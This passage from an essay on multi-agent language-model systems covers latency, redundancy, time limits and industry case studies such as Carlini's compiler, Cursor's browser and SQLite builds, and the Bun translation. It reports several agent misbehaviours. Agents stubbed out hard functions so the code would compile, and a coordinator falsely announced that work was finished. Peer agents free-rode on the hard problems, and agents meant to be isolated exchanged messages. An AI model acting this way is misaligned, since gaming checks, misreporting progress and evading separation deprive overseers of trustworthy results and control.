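Running more agents at once can also slow each one down. Barazandeh and colleagues sent requests to a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a single graphics processor. When they raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56, the processor produced three times as much text in total, but the share of reasoned answers that met a 45-second limit fell from 79.2% to 1.4%. Each answer started later and was generated about half as fast. The 90-minute estimate for the tree therefore holds only if there is enough computing power to run 625 agents at full speed, and sending every subtask to two agents would double the computing power required.

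*HACO* (2026) proposes deciding separately how much duplicate work each call to a model needs. According to the paper, too much duplication increases delays as well as costs.

Some models are also much slower than others. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) describes a group of models answering school mathematics questions. The fastest took 1.3 seconds, but the group had to wait 15.2 seconds for the slowest.

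*Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) tested running several teams of agents on the same task at once. Accepting the first team's answer and stopping the others saved time without lowering the share of tasks completed. Waiting for several teams and combining their answers raised that share but took longer. Having the teams follow different plans was not significantly better than running the same team several times.

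*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* calculates that if one agent fails 20% of the time, three agents all fail only 0.8% of the time. Like the voting formula, this assumes independent failures. It also assumes that the coordinator can tell which of the three succeeded.

### Choosing the time limit

The guide recommends giving each agent limits on steps, tokens and time. A coordinator might choose the time limit by comparing several, as *Enhancing Reliability in LLM-Integrated Robotic Systems* (2025) did with limits of 60 to 150 seconds for robots controlled by a language model. A limit of 100 seconds allowed roughly 15 to 25 decisions, and attempts that went past about 25 steps almost never succeeded. Limits of 60 or 80 seconds cut off more attempts too early, especially in harder conditions. With limits of 120 or 150 seconds, the extra time was mostly wasted because it rarely turned a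 failure into a success.

The late answers in the laboratory simulation were the most valuable, but the robots' late attempts were nearly worthless. A likely reason is that the laboratory model was still making progress when time ran out, while a robot that had taken 25 steps was probably stuck. A coordinator can tell which case applies by letting some late agents finish and checking how valuable their answers are.

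A faster model doesn't necessarily get much more done before a deadline. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), agents spent 54–73% of their time waiting for tool calls to finish, such as running code they had written. The time limit therefore mostly restricted how much code they could run.

Models can also learn to plan around a deadline. *Timely Machine* (2026) trained models with time budgets and found that they finished on time more often than models trained only on examples. According to *AgentTime* (2026), the training rewards models for using their whole budget, so it differs from the rewards for speed or low token use described earlier. *Timely Machine* leaves open how to train a model whose delays come from waiting for another model, as a coordinator's usually do.

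### Answers that don't match

Duplicate work is useful to BOINC because a program can compare the results. But different processors round numbers differently, so two correct results may not be identical. *The Einstein@Home search for periodic gravitational waves in LIGO S4 data* (2008) explains that this is why the project's server couldn't just compare files byte by byte. Each BOINC project can instead decide how close two results have to be to count as matching. In some physical simulations, tiny differences grow until the results look unrelated, so BOINC sends all copies of such a job to computers of the same type, which produce identical results.

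There is no such rule for open-ended answers. Two good summaries of a chapter may share no sentences, and two experts may both advise against eye surgery for conflicting reasons. The coordinator needs another agent to judge whether the answers agree and which is better. That takes another turn, and the judgment may also be late or wrong. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* points out that agents can happen to agree at one moment and then change their answers as they keep reasoning.

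Sending copies of a task to similar machines would be a mistake with language models. BOINC mainly guards against faulty hardware and dishonest owners, and two computers of the same type don't usually share a fault or an owner. But two copies of one model often make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Using different models makes shared mistakes less likely but makes the answers harder to compare.

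Accepting the first answer carries a risk that MapReduce doesn't have, because the first agent to finish may be the one that thought least. This doesn't always do harm, since the teams that stopped at the first finisher completed as many tasks as before. When a subtask comes with a test, the coordinator can avoid the risk by testing each answer as it arrives and keeping the first one that passes. It could do this if several agents were writing a function that recognises prime numbers, for example.

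## Teams of language-model agents in real use

Most of what outsiders know about teams of agents in commercial use comes from the companies that built them. These companies report their own figures and sell the models or tools involved, but their engineers often explain in detail how they divided the work and what went wrong.

### A research team with separate contexts

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a feature that answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. A coordinator makes a plan and saves it outside its context, because the system cuts off any context beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, usually three to five at once. Each searches independently in its own context and sends back a summary of its findings. The coordinator either writes the answer or orders more research, and a final agent matches the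 claims to their sources.

At first the coordinator wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. Anthropic's engineers now have the coordinator give each subagent an objective, a format for its answer, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its subtask. They also suggest letting subagents save long results to files and send back only a reference. These references are like the pointers Christiano wanted people in his tree to pass along.

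Anthropic reports that a team with Claude Opus 4 as coordinator and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on an internal test. For example, when asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the team divided up the search and found them, while the single agent searched slowly and failed.

But the team probably had a much larger token budget. In Anthropic's data, a single agent typically uses about four times as many tokens as a chat and a team about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic also found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same budget, even the best type of team gained far less on web research.

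The early system also misjudged how much work a question needed, and sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple one. The engineers added rules to the instructions: one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. The coordinator still waited for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything.

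### The case for a single agent

The day before Anthropic's post, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published the opposite advice. Yan (2025), in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, imagines asking a team of agents to copy the game Flappy Bird. The subagent building the background misreads its subtask and makes something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the one building the bird makes a bird that doesn't move like the original. A third agent then has to combine the two.

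Showing both subagents the original request might prevent the misreading, but the bird and the background could still end up in different styles, because each subagent has to make choices that nobody specified and can't see the other's choices. Yan therefore recommended a single agent that does everything in order and sees all of its earlier decisions. For very long jobs, he suggested a second model that summarises the history, which he admitted is hard to get right.

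Anthropic and Cognition disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Anthropic's subagents only collected information, and agents can read the same page without interfering with each other. Anthropic said most coding was a poor fit for teams of agents because the parts depend on one another. Cognition's Yan accepted subagents that answer a well-defined question and don't write code.

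Both companies have since moved towards larger teams. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that Cognition now uses several agents on a task as long as only one writes code and the others review it or give advice. Devin can also act as a manager that splits a large job among other copies of Devin, although this took a lot of work. The managers gave overly detailed instructions when they had little information about the code, and wrote them as if the other copies had the same information. A copy that found something useful to the others didn't pass it on unless Cognition's engineers had set it up to do so. Yan still considers loosely organised swarms "mostly a distraction".

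At Anthropic, a researcher had 16 agents writing the same program by February 2026.

### A compiler with no coordinator

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an experiment in which copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a processor can run. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000.

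Agents claimed subtasks without a coordinator, each by adding a small file with the subtask's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same one, Git, the software that tracked everyone's changes, made the second agent choose again. Each agent worked on its own copy of the program and then merged its changes with everyone else's. Often two agents had changed the same lines, and the agent doing the merging had to resolve this merge conflict.

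Every session started with an empty context, as in Ought's relay, so Carlini told the agents to keep notes on their progress. He also had the tests print only a few lines, to keep useless text out of the agents' contexts. Because the agents had no sense of time and would run tests for hours, he added a quick option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent's sample stayed the same from run to run, so the agent could tell when it had broken something, and the different agents' samples together covered all the tests.

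The 16 agents could easily divide the work while hundreds of separate tests were failing, because each agent could take a different test. But compiling the Linux operating system was one enormous test, so all 16 ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes.

Carlini got round this by compiling most of Linux's files with GCC, an established compiler that he could trust, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the result worked, the bug wasn't in that selection. If it failed, an agent could move some of those files back to GCC and try again until it found the ones that caused the failure. Different agents could now look for different bugs. Some bugs appeared only when two particular files were compiled together, and those needed a further search for pairs.

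According to Carlini, the compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processors and passes 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Its code for one early stage of starting up a PC took more than 60 kilobytes, over Linux's limit of 32, so GCC compiles that stage instead. Its own versions of two companion tools were still buggy. The programs it produces run slower than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off, although one agent's whole job was to make them faster. Towards the end of the project, new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

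Chris Lattner, an outside expert who created the compiler project LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026) in *The Claude C Compiler*.

### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, also began without a coordinator. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that agents of equal rank claimed subtasks in a shared file, which they had to lock before changing. They held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 agents got through about as much work as two or three. After a simpler system replaced the locks, the agents still made small, safe changes, and none took on the difficult parts.

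Lin then tried several ways of assigning responsibility. In one, a planner wrote a full plan at the start, but the whole system had to wait for the slowest worker and couldn't adjust when the plan was wrong. In another, one agent did the planning, supervising, reviewing and merging. It sometimes stopped for no reason, did the work itself or announced that the job was finished when it wasn't.

In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes the design he settled on, which is a tree. A planner at the top splits the job and can hand part of it to another planner, which can split it again. Workers at the bottom each do one subtask on their own copy of the program. They have no information about the larger system and don't communicate with other agents while they work. When a worker finishes, it sends the planner that requested the work a report with the result and any concerns, surprises and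 departures from the instructions. This is about as close as any system in use comes to factored cognition, except that the workers can look through the rest of the code.

Cursor used the system to build a web browser. It ran for a week without help, with hundreds of agents at a time, and wrote over a million lines of code. At one stage an extra agent checked and merged everyone's work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it and let the workers resolve their own conflicts. He also stopped requiring every change to be free of errors, because one typing mistake could stop the whole system while many agents tried to fix it at once. After that, the number of errors stayed small and steady, but somebody has to clean them up before a release.

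Cursor never meant people to use the browser. Lin blames many of its faults on his own instructions. When he told the agents to implement the web's technical standards, they spent time on obscure features. They ignored speed until he demanded it and enforced time limits. The first version's design couldn't be extended into a full browser.

In July 2026, Cursor compared this system with a newer one. Both had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code or the internet. Cursor scored the results with millions of database queries whose right answers it knew, and the agents didn't know that this test existed. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* gives these results:

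| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Score after four hours, across different models | 11–77% | 73–85% |
| Merge conflicts, using Grok 4.5 | About 70,000 | Under 1,000 |
| Conflicts in the most disputed file, using Grok 4.5 | 7,771 | 47 |
| Lines of code, with Opus 4.8 planning | 19,013 | 4,645 |
| Lines of code, with Fable 5 planning | 64,305 | 9,908 |

The newer system eventually scored 100% with every choice of models. In the older one, two planners with no information about each other often designed the same thing in different ways, which is Yan's objection on a larger scale. In the newer system, planners record their decisions in shared documents, code that depends on a decision has to refer to the document, and a neutral agent settles merge conflicts.

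Activity was a poor guide to progress. With Grok 4.5, the older system recorded 68,000 changes in two hours and the newer one only about 1,000, yet the newer one did better.

Most of the work didn't need an expensive model. When GPT-5.5 filled every role, the workers cost $9,373. With Opus 4.8 as planner and Cursor's cheaper Composer 2.5 model as worker, the workers cost $411 and the whole job cost $1,339. The planner produced a small share of the text but accounted for two thirds of that total.

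### Translating Bun

Jarred Sumner's project was much easier to divide because he was translating an existing program, Bun, which he had created to run JavaScript programs. Bun had 535,496 lines in the language Zig, and he was tired of crashes and memory leaks that the rules of another language, Rust, would largely prevent. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that agents translated it in 11 days in May 2026 for about $165,000. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he used an unreleased Anthropic model.

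He supervised the agents through about 50 workflows, each a loop that handed out one kind of subtask. Before any translation began, he spent three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and agents recorded how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. The resulting documents settled many choices that separate agents might have made differently. He tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448.

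Two minutes into the full run, the agents began interfering with one another. One used a Git command that sets aside all unfinished changes, another restored them, and a third erased them. Giving each agent its own copy of Bun would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned every Git command except the one that saves a specific file. He then split the agents into four groups of 16, with one copy of Bun per group.

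For each piece, one agent wrote the code, two reviewed it and another made the corrections. The first complete translation didn't work at all. After the agents reorganised it, the Rust compiler found about 16,000 errors. A program sorted them by the part of Bun they came from and divided them among the 64 agents.

Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks, were written in a third language, so they worked on the translation without changes. In two days, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on all six types of computer that Bun supports. He says nobody skipped or deleted a test.

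The new Bun passed the old tests, but a translation can introduce mistakes that those tests don't cover. Sumner didn't consider the merged version ready for release. It also contained code that bypasses some of Rust's protections, and he planned to reduce the amount of such code gradually.

Anthropic put the new Bun into its coding product, Claude Code, in June, and Sumner says that barely anyone noticed. Willison (2026) found the version number of a not-yet-released Bun in his own copy of Claude Code. This is evidence that Anthropic is using the new Bun, but not that it works as well as the old one.

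### Tests and reviewers in place of pay

None of these agents earned anything for good work. Their habits came from training, and the coordinator influenced them by giving instructions and deciding which work to keep. If code failed a test, an agent had to try again.

A test, like a badly designed bonus, can reward the wrong work. When Sumner asked the agents to get all the code to compile, some replaced the difficult functions with empty ones, which also compile. Others wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and the setup around them, because agents will solve the wrong problem if the test is even slightly wrong.

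Retries make a good test more important. Suppose a test accepts all correct code and 5% of faulty code, and an agent keeps trying until its code passes. If half of its attempts are correct, about 5% of the accepted code is faulty. That share rises to 31% if one attempt in ten is correct, and to 83% if one in a hundred is. On the hardest subtasks, an agent that never gives up will mostly deliver faulty code that passed the test.

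Reviewers can catch some of these. Yan reports that Cognition's reviewing agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes Devin submits, and that 58% of them are severe. He doesn't say how many it misses. Sumner describes a bug that would have made the program release the same piece of memory twice. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer noticed the problem.

Sumner and Yan both give the reviewer only the changed code, without the author's reasoning, but for different reasons. Sumner thinks the agent that wrote the code wants it accepted. Yan says agents have no egos, and that a reviewer does better because its context isn't full of hours of earlier work. Sumner's results can't settle this, because his reviewers started with an empty context and were also told to assume the code was wrong.

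Starting an agent with an empty context doesn't remove mistakes that come from training. Yan assumes that training is now good enough that this matters little, which is hard to reconcile with the models that chose the same wrong answers about Colombian law. Cursor tried showing one reviewer the worker's full record, another only the result, and a third only the program as a whole. None caught everything, but together they were more reliable. Reviewers would add less if they weren't actually separate. In August 2026, the research organisation METR reported that agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages, so a coordinator has to verify the separation.

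Responsibility also had some of the same effect as pay. The equal agents in Cursor's first system behaved like free-riders, leaving the hard problems to others, though they had no reward to protect. Lin got the hard parts done by making one agent responsible for each area. Holmström and Milgrom reached a similar conclusion about employees, but theirs depends on pay.

### No control group, and tasks that came with tests

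Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Carlini says his compiler cost a fraction of what writing it himself would have cost. Both are experienced enough to make a good guess, but neither had people, or a single agent, do the same job for comparison. Cursor's SQLite test compared two systems on one task, but both were teams. The better evidence on whether a team beats one agent still comes from controlled experiments on much smaller tasks, such as those by Kim and colleagues and by Yang and Shi.

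Companies also have little reason to publish a project that never worked. All three engineers are frank about their false starts, but their projects all eventually produced something worth showing. Carlini comes closest to reporting failures, because he had given the same compiler project to earlier models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any big real program. These results suggest that a better model made much of the difference, but they don't show much about whether 16 agents were better than one.

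The engineers also chose tasks that suited the method. The compiler could be tested with existing test suites and compared with GCC. SQLite had a detailed manual and millions of queries with known answers, and Bun had its own tests and a complete working original. Yan points out that the best-known demonstrations all have a simple measure of success that a program can check, which most real software lacks.

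Most agents in use get much less freedom than these did. In a study from late 2025 that The Decoder cites, 68% of agents in production took at most ten steps before a person intervened.
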